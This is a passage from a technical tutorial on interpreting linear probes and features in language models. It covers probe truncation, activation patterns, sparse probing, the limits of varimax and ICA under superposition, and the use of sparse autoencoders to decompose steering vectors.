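Varimax can't rotate a single probe, and sparse PCA on one direction only keeps the largest entries, so a researcher may as well truncate the probe directly by keeping the k weights with the largest absolute values and setting the rest to zero. A researcher can also keep those k neurons but train new weights for them, or use sparse probing, which limits the number of neurons from the start of training.

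Even plain truncation requires fitting a new offset b. Dropping a neuron removes its weight times its activation from every score. Most neurons have a nonzero average activation, so dropping 14,000 of them can move all the scores past the old threshold. Refitting the remaining weights too takes little extra computation, and it matters when neurons are correlated.

### How much a random direction keeps

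The largest weights of any direction hold more than their proportional share of its squared length, even if the direction is pure noise. To find out how much more, draw 14,336 weights independently from a standard Gaussian. The top 100 make up a fraction f = 100/14,336, or 0.70%. They are roughly the weights whose absolute value exceeds t, where t satisfies P(|Z| > t) = f for a standard Gaussian Z. This gives t ≈ 2.70. The average of Z² is 1, so the share of squared length beyond t is the part of that average that comes from |Z| > t. Integration by parts gives

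share = f + 2tφ(t) ≈ 0.0070 + 0.0565 ≈ 0.064,

where φ is the Gaussian density. The top 100 weights therefore hold about 6.4% of the squared length, nine times their proportional share. The cosine between the truncated direction and the whole is the square root of the share, about 0.25.

| Weights kept | Share of squared length | Cosine with the full direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9% | 0.10 |
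| 30 | 2.4% | 0.15 |
| 100 | 6.4% | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 35% | 0.59 |

To count as sparse, a probe's concentration has to exceed these figures. Even in a random direction, 7% of the neurons hold a third of the squared length, so the same share in a probe is not evidence of sparsity. The Gaussian baseline is also a little too easy to exceed, because real neurons differ in scale. A difference of means has more sampling error for neurons that vary more, so a few high-variance neurons can dominate a direction that contains only error. A stricter baseline is to shuffle the labels, retrain the probe the same way, and measure the share of squared length held by its top 100 weights.

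### Large weights on neurons that know nothing

A probe can beat every baseline and still give large weights to neurons that only help cancel noise, like neuron B in the first section. For example, suppose neuron 1 has activation s + n and neuron 2 has activation n, where s is the signal (variance 1) and n is unrelated noise (variance 4). The best probe has weights (1, −1) and recovers s exactly.

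Dropping neuron 2 lowers the score's correlation with the signal from 1 to 1/√5, or about 0.45, even though neuron 2 carries no information about the signal by itself. Refitting doesn't help, because changing the weight of the one remaining neuron only rescales the score.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) makes this argument about brain recordings and gives an example in which the uninformative channel gets the larger weight. Two classes have averages of 1.5 and −1.5 on channel 1 and equal averages on channel 2, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. Fisher's discriminant then has weights proportional to (1, 2), so truncating it to its largest weight would keep only channel 2. The full discriminant's scores correlate with the class label at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for channel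 1 alone and 0.04 for channel 2 alone.

Such losses can occur even when the kept neurons hold nearly all of the probe's squared length. Suppose the noise n from the first example reaches 100 other neurons instead of just one, and each adds its own independent noise, also with variance 4. The best probe gives neuron 1 a weight of 1 and each of the other hundred a weight of about −0.01, because their average is a good estimate of n. Neuron 1 holds 99% of the squared length, but dropping the others lowers the correlation with the signal from 0.98 to 0.45.

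A better check is the correlation between the scores of the short probe u and the full probe w,

uᵀCw / √(uᵀCu · wᵀCw),

where C is the covariance matrix of the activations. This is a cosine in which directions count in proportion to how much the data vary along them. In the last example it is 0.46, while the ordinary cosine is 0.995.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, tested ordinary and weighted cosines on logistic probes for 24 datasets, using residual-stream activations from Llama and Qwen models. They measured how well a probe trained on one dataset separated the classes of another, and compared this with the cosine between that probe and one trained on the second dataset. A linear fit on the weighted cosine explained at least 93% of the variance in performance in every condition, compared with 6% to 72% for the ordinary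 cosine. They did not test truncated probes or MLP neurons, and the fit was worse when the reference direction was a difference of means. Still, their results are a good reason not to judge a cut by how much of the probe's squared length it keeps.

### Turning weights into a pattern

Haufe and colleagues also give a formula for finding the neurons that do vary with a probe's score. For a single probe with weights w, the activation pattern is

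q = Cw / (wᵀCw).

Entry i of q is the covariance between neuron i and the probe's score, divided by the variance of the score. It estimates how much the neuron's activation changes, on average, when the score rises by one. In the two-neuron example, C has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4), so the weights (1, −1) become the pattern (1, 0), which correctly leaves out neuron 2. In the example with a hundred extra neurons, the pattern also has only one nonzero entry.

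If the probe is a least-squares regression or Fisher's discriminant, the pattern is proportional to the difference of means, so a researcher with the labels can compute it without training a probe. With a penalised logistic probe, the pattern and the difference of means may differ. The pattern is then more useful for explaining a particular probe, especially one that may rely on the wrong cue, because it describes what varies with that probe's score.

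Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on simulated recordings from 64 channels, where a signal and a much stronger distractor overlapped in one corner of the grid. Across 100 datasets, the converted patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the signal's true pattern. The raw weights had correlations of 0.44 for unpenalised logistic regression, 0.65 with a lasso penalty and 0.76 with a ridge penalty. They also varied much more between datasets, partly because the simulation deliberately varied the noise covariance. The lasso produced a short list, but it included large weights in a corner that contained only the distractor, so a sparse probe is no easier to interpret, neuron by neuron, than a dense one.

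Trained image classifiers have the same problem. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, added timestamps to some of the melanoma pictures in a skin-image dataset, then looked for the timestamp direction inside a network trained on it. The units with the largest classifier weights responded to a mixture of things, while those with the largest pattern entries responded to the timestamps. Across three datasets and all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the pattern was closer than the classifier weights to the change in activations when the concept was added to an image, but the weights separated the classes better. The comparison of directions somewhat favours the pattern, because a difference of means is close to an average of such changes. But that average is also what one needs to find which neurons respond to a concept.

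Someone building a small detector should cut the weights down to a few neurons that work well together, then refit. To explain what the probe responds to, it is better to cut down the pattern and keep the full probe for making predictions. The pattern also seems the better starting point for steering, because Sadeghi and Becker found that the best steering directions lay closer to the difference of means than the best probes usually did.

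Making a probe's weights sparse does not necessarily make its pattern sparse, or vice versa. In the earlier case of 1,000 neurons with almost the same signal, a probe needs only one of them, but its pattern has 1,000 large entries. In the example with the extra hundred neurons, the probe has 101 nonzero weights, but its pattern contains only one neuron. Haufe and colleagues suggest adding a lasso penalty to the pattern when one expects few channels to carry the signal. For a single probe, this amounts to soft-thresholding each entry separately, so it does not remove a neuron just because another neuron resembles it.

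Patterns can also mislead, because a neuron that responds only to a related property will have a large entry if the two properties occur together in the training data. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) notes that pattern-based directions for different concepts can become entangled in this way. For example, if the true statements in a dataset are longer than the false ones, neurons that respond to length will appear in a truthfulness pattern, and only a better choice of examples will remove them.

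### Sparse probing in the Pythia models

Gurnee and colleagues carried out the main early study of short probes in language models, training classifiers on at most k neurons of an MLP layer. They covered more than 100 features in ten categories, including parts of speech, programming languages and facts about people, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The models are small by today's standards, but their comparison of methods is still useful.

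Finding the best k neurons is NP-hard in general, so they compared several shortcuts. Three of these rank neurons by difference of means, by mutual information with the label, or by their weights in a lasso-penalised probe. Another trains a probe, keeps the neurons with the largest weights, retrains on those, and repeats with fewer neurons each time. For small k, a solver can search for a provably optimal set. They always trained a fresh logistic regression on the selected neurons. The scores below are F1 scores, averaged over models and features using the best layer for each. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and has a maximum of 1.

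| Selection method | F1 with 1 neuron | F1 with 8 neurons | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32 |
| Lasso-penalised weights | 0.818 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Optimal search | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53 |

The simplest ranking works as well as any other method for selecting one neuron. For selecting eight, the methods that consider neurons jointly do slightly better, as one would expect if some neurons help by cancelling noise. The optimal search often hit its one-minute limit, so its selections weren't always optimal.

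The row for random neurons may be the most important, because an F1 of 0.89 from eight neurons is less impressive when eight random neurons reach 0.755. Gurnee and colleagues usually kept only the 1,024 neurons in each layer with the largest mean differences before training any probe. If the random neurons also came from that shortlist, random neurons drawn from the whole layer would score lower.

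They found the polysemantic neurons in early layers by probing for 21 compound words. Many of these neurons could individually separate a compound almost perfectly from phrases that shared just one of its words, and their other meanings became apparent only in a wider sample of text. A high score on a probing dataset is therefore weak evidence about what a neuron does elsewhere. To check whether neurons were still better units than arbitrary directions, they compared the 50 best neurons in each of four early layers with the 50 best axes of a random basis. The neurons predicted the compounds better.

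Middle layers contained neurons that seemed to respond to one kind of context, such as French text, Go code, or US patent documents. One neuron was active on the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the smallest model's prediction loss on French text by 8% and barely changed its loss on other text. In the largest model, the increase on French text was 0.2%. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't rule out that these neurons have additional, rare meanings, which would hardly show up in a random sample of text.

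Truthfulness was one of their failures. On a dataset of true and false factual statements, accuracy kept improving until the probe had about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% in the best layer. That is also the size of their usual shortlist, so the improvement may have stopped because there were no more neurons to add. They suspect that even this probe detected the model's confusion at an unexpected word rather than falsehood. Short lists may thus be easiest to find for properties like language or file type, and hardest for some of the properties that people most want to probe. (A 2026 study, covered later, uses sparse probing to compare neurons with transcoders, which are sparse learned replacements for MLP layers.)

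### Why the selected neurons change

A short list of neurons can work well and still be largely arbitrary. Suppose a property depends on ten signals, and each signal is present in two almost identical neurons. A probe limited to ten neurons needs one from each pair, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different lists perform about equally well. Two researchers who fit probes on different samples of text would agree on only five of the ten neurons on average.

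Correlation between neurons makes the probe's weights unstable. In a least-squares probe on two neurons with correlation ρ, the sampling variance of each weight is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.99, the variance is about 50 times as large as for uncorrelated neurons, so small changes in the data can change which weight is larger or make one negative. A ridge penalty stabilizes the weights by spreading weight across correlated neurons, but each neuron in a large group then gets a small weight, and truncation may remove the whole group. A lasso penalty tends to keep one neuron from such a group and drop the others.

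The difference of means avoids this problem because each neuron's entry depends on that neuron alone. But its top entries may be near-duplicates, as with thresholded principal components. Near-duplicates are wasteful in a detector but useful to someone who wants to find every neuron that responds to the property.

Gurnee and colleagues warn that sparse probing can miss important neurons that are redundant within the dataset. To find them, they suggest repeatedly removing the selected neurons and retraining on the rest until performance drops. It also helps to repeat the selection on many random halves of the data and report how often each neuron is selected. If one neuron is selected in half of the runs and a highly correlated neuron is selected in the other half, it is better to report the pair than either neuron alone.

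### Writing a probe as a sum of examples

Leask and Al Moubayed shorten a probe without selecting any neurons. They rewrite its direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten of the model's own activations, and report that the short version keeps its performance on the task:

w ≈ c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c₁₀x₁₀.

Each xⱼ is the activation vector for one token in one text, so a person can read the probe as ten pieces of text with positive or negative coefficients. To score a new input, the probe takes the dot product of the input's activation with each xⱼ, multiplies it by that example's coefficient, and sums the results. An input scores highly if its activation resembles the positive examples and not the negative ones.

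Many ordinary probes are already weighted sums of training activations, but they use thousands of examples, and the new step is reducing that number to ten. The difference of means gives each positive example a coefficient of 1/n₁ and each negative one −1/n₀, where n₁ and n₀ are the class sizes. A logistic probe with a ridge penalty is also an exact weighted sum of its training activations.

Leask's earlier work suggests one way to find the ten. In *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) break down activations using a dictionary of other activations, each labelled with its source text and token. The algorithm they use, matching pursuit, would also work on a probe direction.

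1. Find the activation in the dictionary that has the largest dot product, in absolute value, with the vector to be explained. (The dictionary entries all have unit length.)
2. Subtract the vector's projection onto that activation.
3. Repeat with what is left, until the sum has the desired number of terms.

This kind of sum also needs a chance baseline. If the dictionary held a million random vectors in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, the best ten would capture only about 5% of a random direction's squared length. A short sum that comes much closer to the probe than this is evidence that the probe lies near directions the model's activations take. As with neurons, though, the correlation between scores is a better guide to performance than the cosine.

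Leask and Al Moubayed also report that their probes are invariant to affine transformations of the activation space, meaning any combination of shifts, rotations and stretches. A rotation preserves plain dot products but a stretch does not, so full invariance needs a correction such as whitening. They found that when a base model's probe works poorly on a fine-tuned version, this is sometimes partly due to a simple affine transformation. In principle, one could run the same ten texts through the fine-tuned model and rebuild the probe from the new activations. A list of neuron weights can't be rebuilt this way if fine-tuning has moved the representation.

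Ten examples can still be hard to interpret. A token's activation reflects its topic, grammar and position in the text as well as the probed property, and we can't tell from the coefficient which of these the probe uses. If a truthfulness probe gave a large positive coefficient to the last word of "Paris is the capital of France", we would need further tests to find out whether the probe responds to truth, geography or short sentences. The list also doesn't show which neurons are responsible, since each of the ten activations can involve every neuron in the layer.

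## Why orthogonal axes fail when features share neurons

Varimax can fail when neurons are polysemantic, and the remedy depends on the directions of the features. The features may be orthogonal to one another but not aligned with the neurons, they may be oblique, or they may outnumber the dimensions.

### Tilted, oblique and too many

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and two features have the directions (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707). Each neuron responds to both features, even though the features are orthogonal and the layer has a dimension for each. Because a rotation alone can make neurons polysemantic like this, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by the feature directions rather than by the neurons. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees aligns each axis with one feature. This rotation has to come from the scores on many inputs,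 because varimax on the loadings would return the original two neurons.

Now let the directions be (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Neuron 1 responds to both features, and no pair of orthogonal axes matches both directions. Oblique rotation can match them, because it lets the axes lean towards each other. ICA can match them too, thanks to whitening. Write x = As, where the columns of A are the feature directions and s holds independent activations with variance one. The covariance of x is then C = AAᵀ. Whitening multiplies x by K, the inverse square root of C, which turns the feature directions into the columns of KA. These satisfy

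(KA)(KA)ᵀ = KCK = I.

If there are as many features as dimensions, KA is square, so the whitened features are orthogonal and a rotation can find them. Undoing the whitening recovers the oblique directions. In the example, the first feature's activation is x₁ − 0.75x₂ and the second's is 1.25x₂, so we can read each without interference from the other.

With three features over two neurons, KA has two rows and three columns. The rows are still orthonormal, but the columns are three vectors in a plane, so they can't all be at right angles to each other. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) notes that the features' directions may still be recoverable, but the directions no longer determine the activations.

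The earlier count of about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B can't tell these three cases apart.

### Three features over two neurons

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of superposition in which two neurons represent three colours. Red has the direction (1, 0), green (−0.5, 0.866) and blue (−0.5, −0.866). The directions are 120 degrees apart, so every pair has a cosine of −0.5. Three unit vectors in a plane can't have a coherence below 0.5, so the features interfere as little as possible. Both neurons are still polysemantic. Red raises neuron 1 while green and blue lower it, and green raises neuron 2 while blue lowers it.

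Varimax operates on a table with a row for each feature and a column for each axis. Each entry is the projection of a feature on an axis.

| Angle of the axis | Red | Green | Blue | Sum of squares | Sum of fourth powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.866 | −0.866 | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| 15° | 0.966 | −0.259 | −0.707 | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| 105° | −0.259 | 0.966 | −0.707 | 1.5 | 1.125 |

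The last two columns are the same at every angle, not just at these four. For an axis at angle θ, the sum of fourth powers is

cos⁴θ + cos⁴(θ − 120°) + cos⁴(θ − 240°) = 9/8.

The identity cos⁴θ = 3/8 + (cos 2θ)/2 + (cos 4θ)/8 shows why. Over three equally spaced angles, the cos 2θ and cos 4θ terms each sum to zero, so cos⁴θ always sums to 9/8. The sum of cos²θ is constant for the same reason. Kaiser's criterion depends only on these two sums, so it equals 0.25 for every pair of orthogonal axes, and the axes varimax returns depend on where it started.

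Kurtosis ties as well. Suppose the three activations are independent and have the same distribution, with kurtosis κ. After rescaling to unit variance, the squared weights of the three features on any axis add up to 1 and their fourth powers add up to 1/2. The formula of Han and Zhang then gives every axis a kurtosis of

3 + (κ − 3)/2.

If each feature is present on 1% of inputs, κ is 98 and every axis has a kurtosis of about 50. The tails are extremely heavy, but they are equally heavy along every axis, so ICA based on kurtosis cannot identify a best set of axes either.

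A person could identify the features from a scatter plot. At these rates, about 99% of the inputs with any feature present have exactly one, so nearly all the points lie at the origin or along three rays from it, 120 degrees apart. The fourth power is the wrong criterion for finding these features, and no criterion could fit three rays with two perpendicular axes.

### What the exact tie requires

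The tie requires equal spacing, equal strength and a criterion that uses no power above the fourth. For kurtosis, the activations must also be independent and have equal kurtosis. If the activations are never negative, as in the colour example, their distribution is skewed, and the skewness of the projection varies with the angle as cos 3θ. A search for one skewed axis at a time could then find red, green and blue in turn, though no orthogonal pair of axes would contain two of them.

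When activations are symmetric, the information lies in still higher powers and can be very hard to extract. *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate* (Xiao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies any number of equally spaced features in a plane. For a particular non-Gaussian distribution, it proves that the data determine the features' common angle up to multiples of the spacing between them, but that the number of observations needed grows exponentially with the number of features. With ten features, estimating the angle to within 4.5 degrees three times out of four takes at least about 60 million observations, even when everything else about the features is known. Most language features are probably far sparser than this distribution, so the figure shows the risk of relying on moments but doesn't estimate how many observations real layers would need.

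Unequal strengths break the tie but only partly solve the problem. If red is twice as strong as the others, the variance is 4.5 along red and 1.5 at right angles to it, so even PCA finds red. The varimax score on the rescaled table is 3.25 for a pair of axes that includes red and 1.25 for a pair turned 45 degrees from it. If the features have equal kurtosis, ICA selects the same axes as varimax. The other axis then has green at its positive end and blue at its negative end. It could still be read by labeling the two ends separately, as Choi and colleagues do for neurons. But d axes have only 2d ends, so they can carry at most 2d labels.

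Xiao and colleagues show that unequal spacing can also make the covariance informative, but that this helps less as the spacing gets closer to equal. Near-ties therefore matter in practice too, because the criterion's maximum is so shallow that sampling noise can move it.

Small networks can learn symmetric arrangements like this one. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), networks that store independent, equally important and equally sparse features arrange them in regular shapes such as pentagons and tetrahedra. Differences in importance or sparsity deform these shapes. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves for such toy models that the features form tight frames within separate subspaces. In a tight frame, independent features of equal variance produce the same variance in every direction, so PCA cannot single out any direction. A tie in kurtosis requires more symmetry. For example,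 two orthogonal features also form a tight frame, but maximizing kurtosis easily recovers them. *Toy Models of Superposition* warns that the regular shapes may be partly specific to the toy model, so a language model's features may not be so neatly spaced.

### How sparsity makes room for more features

An overcomplete dictionary gives each feature its own direction, but the directions can't all be orthogonal, so the same activation has many descriptions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that a dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) give the same two numbers, because equal amounts of red, green and blue cancel. If a colour may use at most two of the three features, and no negative amounts, only the dark red remains. Penalising the total amount also selects dark red, because 1/3 is less than 7/3. Both methods work as long as the true colours are sparse.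 Salmon uses all three features, so either method would return dark red for it.

In higher dimensions, the number of features that can be active together depends on the method used to read them. Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse a simple method that projects an activation onto every feature direction, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero. If features are either on or off and all pairs of feature directions have the same low absolute cosine, this method identifies every combination of up to about √d active features, where d is the number of dimensions. For nearly all random combinations, the limit is closer to d/log n, where n is the number of features. With 14,336 dimensions and a million features, √d is about 120 and d/log n is about 1,000, but both expressions leave out constant factors. Shi and colleagues report a similar pattern for the width needed to read a given number of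 active features. That width grows almost with the square of the number for a single linear map, but only in proportion to it, up to a logarithmic factor, for sparse optimisation.

Sparse autoencoders put this idea into practice when nobody knows the dictionary in advance. An SAE computes

f = ReLU(Ex + b) and x̂ = Df + c,

where x is an activation, f holds the features' activations, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the columns of D are the dictionary's directions. Training keeps x̂ close to x while a penalty on the sum of f keeps most of its entries at zero. Usually f has many more entries than x. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the penalty as a form of competition, in which a feature may be active only if it contributes enough to the reconstruction.

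The colour example also shows a weakness of this encoder. Let E contain the three colour directions and let b be zero. Red alone gives projections of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which ReLU turns into the correct answer, (1, 0, 0). But for equal amounts of red and green, (1, 1, 0), the encoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has the right features at half strength. No other weights or bias would fix this. To give the correct value for red both alone and alongside green or blue, the encoder's weights for red would have to be at right angles to both green and blue, and the only such vector in a plane is zero. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues more generally that SAE encoders are probably too simple to reach the usual solutions of the sparse coding problem. It adds that those solutions are unique only under conditions such as low coherence, and that whether SAE dictionaries meet these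 conditions is poorly understood.

Decent evidence suggests that sparse codes are easier for people to read than dense ones. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) collects results from intrusion tests of word embeddings with human judges. In one comparison, the judges' accuracy rose from 57% on the raw embeddings to 71% on sparse codes. In another, it rose from 46% on singular vectors to 92% on non-negative sparse codes. Neither comparison isolates the benefit of having more directions than dimensions, because sparsity alone, or the ban on negative entries, could explain the gains.

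SAE features that people can interpret may also not be features the model itself uses. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. SAEs can split one feature of the model into several dictionary entries. A large number of labelled SAE features is therefore weak evidence that the model has more features than dimensions.

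### Sparse groups of neurons that can overlap

SAE directions usually involve every coordinate, so they don't give a short list of neurons. The semi-nonnegative factorisation in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* limits the neurons in each component and lets components share them. It approximates a table A of MLP activations, here with one row per neuron and one column per token, as

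A ≈ ZY, with every entry of Y at least zero.

Each column of Z is a weighted group of neurons, and Y records how strongly each token uses each group. The weights in Z can be positive or negative, and its columns don't have to be orthogonal.

1. Start with random values in Z and Y.
2. Hold Y fixed and find the best Z by least squares, with a small ridge term for stability.
3. In each column of Z, keep the 1% of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B this leaves about 143 neurons per component.
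4. Hold Z fixed and multiply each entry of Y by a positive factor that improves the fit, so that no entry can become negative.
5. Rescale the components and repeat from step 2.

Keeping 5% or 10% of the neurons instead gave similar or slightly lower scores in most layers, which suggests that the extra neurons add little.

The tests covered Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. A language model described each component from its most strongly associated tokens, then wrote five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. More than three-quarters of the components matched the sentences that fit their descriptions better than the neutral ones. On this measure, the components were about as good as features from large public SAEs and better than features from SAEs of the same size trained on the same activations.

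The steering test amplified each component while Llama or Gemma continued the words "I think that", and a language model rated how well the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. The components beat both kinds of SAE in every layer. They often matched or beat the difference of means, even though that method uses labelled examples. But the absolute scores were modest. In Llama, the average combined score ranged from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in layer 23, out of a maximum of 2.

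The comparison with SAEs of equal size probably favours the factorisation, because all the training data came from 200 sentences about 20 concepts and SAEs usually need far more text. The public SAEs had more data, but the test used a random sample of 100 of their features per layer. The experiments show that oblique, overlapping groups of neurons can be useful. They do not test what happens when features outnumber dimensions, because the factorisation had only 100 to 400 components, far fewer than the number of neurons in a Llama layer.

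The components for the seven days of the week show why overlap matters. They share a core of neurons, and each also has its own. Amplifying the core in GPT-2 Large raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0 logits (the model's raw scores for the next token). Amplifying the neurons exclusive to one day raised the score of that day's name by 0.5 to 4.5 logits and lowered most of the others. For example, amplifying Sunday's exclusive neurons raised the score of "Sunday" by 2.6 logits and lowered the other six.

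Orthogonal axes can't represent this arrangement without distorting it. Suppose each day has half its squared length on the shared core and half on its own neurons, so any two days have a cosine of 0.5. Although each axis in the closest orthogonal set has a cosine of 0.89 with its day's true direction, the core's share of its squared length falls from 50% to 12.5%. Each axis also gains small negative weights on the other six days' neurons. A person reading the neuron list for Monday would see too little weight on the core that all days share, and would see some of Tuesday's neurons, which are there only to make the axes orthogonal.

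A broader test suggests that weekdays are not a special case. The method factorised the components into broader "parent" components, and the test compared the words promoted by amplifying a parent with those promoted by amplifying its parts. In Llama, amplifying a parent promoted 46% of the words that its parts promoted, compared with 5% for unrelated components. In Gemma, the figures were 37% and 0%.

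As with ICA components, one can express a probe w trained on the same activations in terms of these groups of neurons. Each column zⱼ of Z gets the coefficient w · zⱼ, which can be negative even though the amounts in Y can't.

### Putting a direction through an SAE

It is tempting to skip the activations and feed the direction itself to an SAE, which would return a list of labelled features in one step. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024), Mayne, Yang and Mahdi explain why this goes wrong. They computed a steering vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, from 340 pairs of prompts. The vector is the average difference between the activations on the two prompts of each pair, so it is a difference of means. It came from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B at layer 14, and they decomposed it with a public SAE for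 that layer. As a control, they also decomposed a vector of zeros. These were the five most active features for the steering vector:

| SAE feature | Steering vector | Zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | not in the top five |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

The two lists are almost the same, so most of the decomposition has nothing to do with corrigibility. The steering vector is much shorter than a normal activation, so the encoder's bias b outweighs it. Making the vector longer doesn't solve the problem. Ordinary activations have a large component on every input, and the SAE's biases are set to cancel it. For example, activations on random text are strongly negative along feature 4888, and a bias of 86.20 brings the result back to about zero. The steering vector is one average minus another, so it lacks this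 constant component, and rescaling can't restore it.

An SAE also cannot assign negative coefficients to features. Among the features active on either positive or negative prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative ones, so their coefficients in the steering vector should be negative, but the SAE can only return zero. This limitation can also make the SAE assign a positive coefficient to an irrelevant feature. Feature 14004 was active on the negative prompts but not the positive ones, and its direction has a cosine of −0.82 with that of feature 3517, which was rarely active on either. The SAE therefore included feature 3517 in its decomposition of the steering vector.

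The same thing happens with the three colours. A probe that detects the absence of red might have the direction (−1, 0). If coefficients can't be negative, the only sparse description of this vector is equal parts green and blue, which is arithmetically correct but would mislead anyone who wanted to know what the probe was for. Negative coefficients allow "minus red", but they also allow "minus green minus blue" as a description of red. Sparsity favours the shorter description here, but the choice may be much closer with thousands of overlapping features.

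Other methods keep the SAE's dictionary but replace its encoder with a search for the coefficients, which avoids the bias. Mayne and colleagues note that these methods still have to handle negative coefficients. They propose decomposing the positive and negative activations separately and subtracting the results. The encoder then receives only normal activations, and the differences can be positive or negative. They had not yet tested this, and using the SAE twice could introduce its errors twice.

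One can likewise decompose the activations instead of the probe direction w, and give each SAE feature the coefficient w · dⱼ, where dⱼ is the feature's dictionary direction. For the probe (−1, 0), the coefficients are −1 for red and 0.5 each for green and blue. These describe how the probe responds to each feature, including side effects such as its positive score for pure green. To find which features account for the gap between the two classes' average scores, one can multiply each coefficient by the difference in that feature's average activation between the classes. As with ICA, one should also check how much of the probe's score the decomposition misses.

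### Training a small SAE on steering vectors

Hiramatsu and colleagues avoid the mismatch by training the SAE on difference vectors. They use only 16 dictionary directions, with about four active per vector. They also leave out the decoder's bias and don't subtract the mean, so every reconstruction is a sum of dictionary directions with positive coefficients. Excluding negative coefficients is less of a problem here, because training can give "less of this feature" its own direction.

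They label each direction by steering the model with it and having another language model describe what changed. They then discard directions that are irrelevant to the data, don't reliably produce the described effect, or duplicate others. One dataset contrasts biomedical questions with general instructions. In the Qwen model's later layer, the four surviving directions concerned cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease. Steering with the difference of means produced a mixture of such topics.

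To measure this, they steered the model on 128 instructions, had a language model name the most prominent new concept in each answer, and computed the average cosine between embeddings of those names. A higher average means a more consistent effect. They also replaced the SAE with the top 16 singular vectors, which are orthogonal, and kept the other steps the same. The number of surviving directions is in brackets.

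| Data | Model and layer | Difference of means | SAE | Singular vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | Qwen2.5-7B, 13 | 0.185 | 0.331 (4) | 0.396 (4) |
| Biomedical | Qwen2.5-7B, 20 | 0.205 | 0.329 (4) | 0.452 (3) |
| Biomedical | Llama-3.1-8B, 15 | 0.176 | 0.455 (2) | 0.554 (5) |
| Biomedical | Llama-3.1-8B, 23 | 0.143 | 0.406 (4) | 0.325 (1) |
| Unsafe answers | Qwen2.5-7B, 13 | 0.504 | 0.438 (7) | 0.384 (7) |
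| Unsafe answers | Qwen2.5-7B, 20 | 0.241 | 0.423 (5) | 0.446 (4) |
| Unsafe answers | Llama-3.1-8B, 15 | 0.193 | 0.551 (6) | 0.373 (4) |
| Unsafe answers | Llama-3.1-8B, 23 | 0.155 | 0.291 (4) | 0.385 (1) |

The SAE's directions were more consistent than the difference of means in seven of the eight settings. In the other setting, the difference of means happened to be almost entirely about cyberattacks. Filtering accounts for part of the gain. Consistency also rose when Hiramatsu and colleagues applied the same filter to randomly chosen difference vectors, though the SAE still did better in most settings.

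More surprisingly, the singular vectors scored higher than the SAE in five of the eight settings, even though they have to be orthogonal. Orthogonality may not constrain them much when there are only 16 directions in a space of thousands of dimensions. The SAE's advantage appeared with larger dictionaries, where it found more and finer concepts while the singular vectors hardly changed. The SAE's directions for the unsafe answers were also closer to the subject of the data. Hiramatsu and colleagues did not rotate the singular vectors, so we don't know whether varimax would have closed the gap.

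They don't regard their decomposition as the only correct one. It depends on the random starting point, the sample and the number of directions, although the concepts were broadly similar across starting points. Someone who explains a probe this way should therefore repeat the training and report only the components that recur. These components are still directions in the residual stream, so finding the neurons behind them also requires the neurons' output directions.

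## Writing a residual-stream direction as a sum of neuron outputs

Most language-model probes read the residual stream, so relating them to neurons requires the neurons' output directions.

### How arbitrary the coordinates are

As the first section explained, one can rotate the stream, and the weight matrices to match, without changing the model's function. *SliceGPT* (2024) shows that this still works in models like Llama, which normalise the stream before each layer. Their normalisation divides the vector by a multiple of its length, which a rotation doesn't change, and the learned scale for each coordinate can move into the next weight matrix. Some older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this subtraction singles out one direction, the one with equal weight on every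 coordinate.

Training could still favour particular axes. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, looked for shared axes in nine independently trained copies of Pythia-70m, which has a 512-dimensional stream. For pairs of copies, McCann fitted the rotation R that best maps one model's activations onto the other's, then measured R's distance from the identity matrix (the square root of the summed squared differences between entries). The average distance was 31.99, close to the √(2 × 512) = 32.00 expected for a random rotation. If both models stored the same features on single coordinates, R would be close to a reordering of the coordinates. The closest reordering was only about 7% nearer to R than the identity was, no more than expected for a random rotation.

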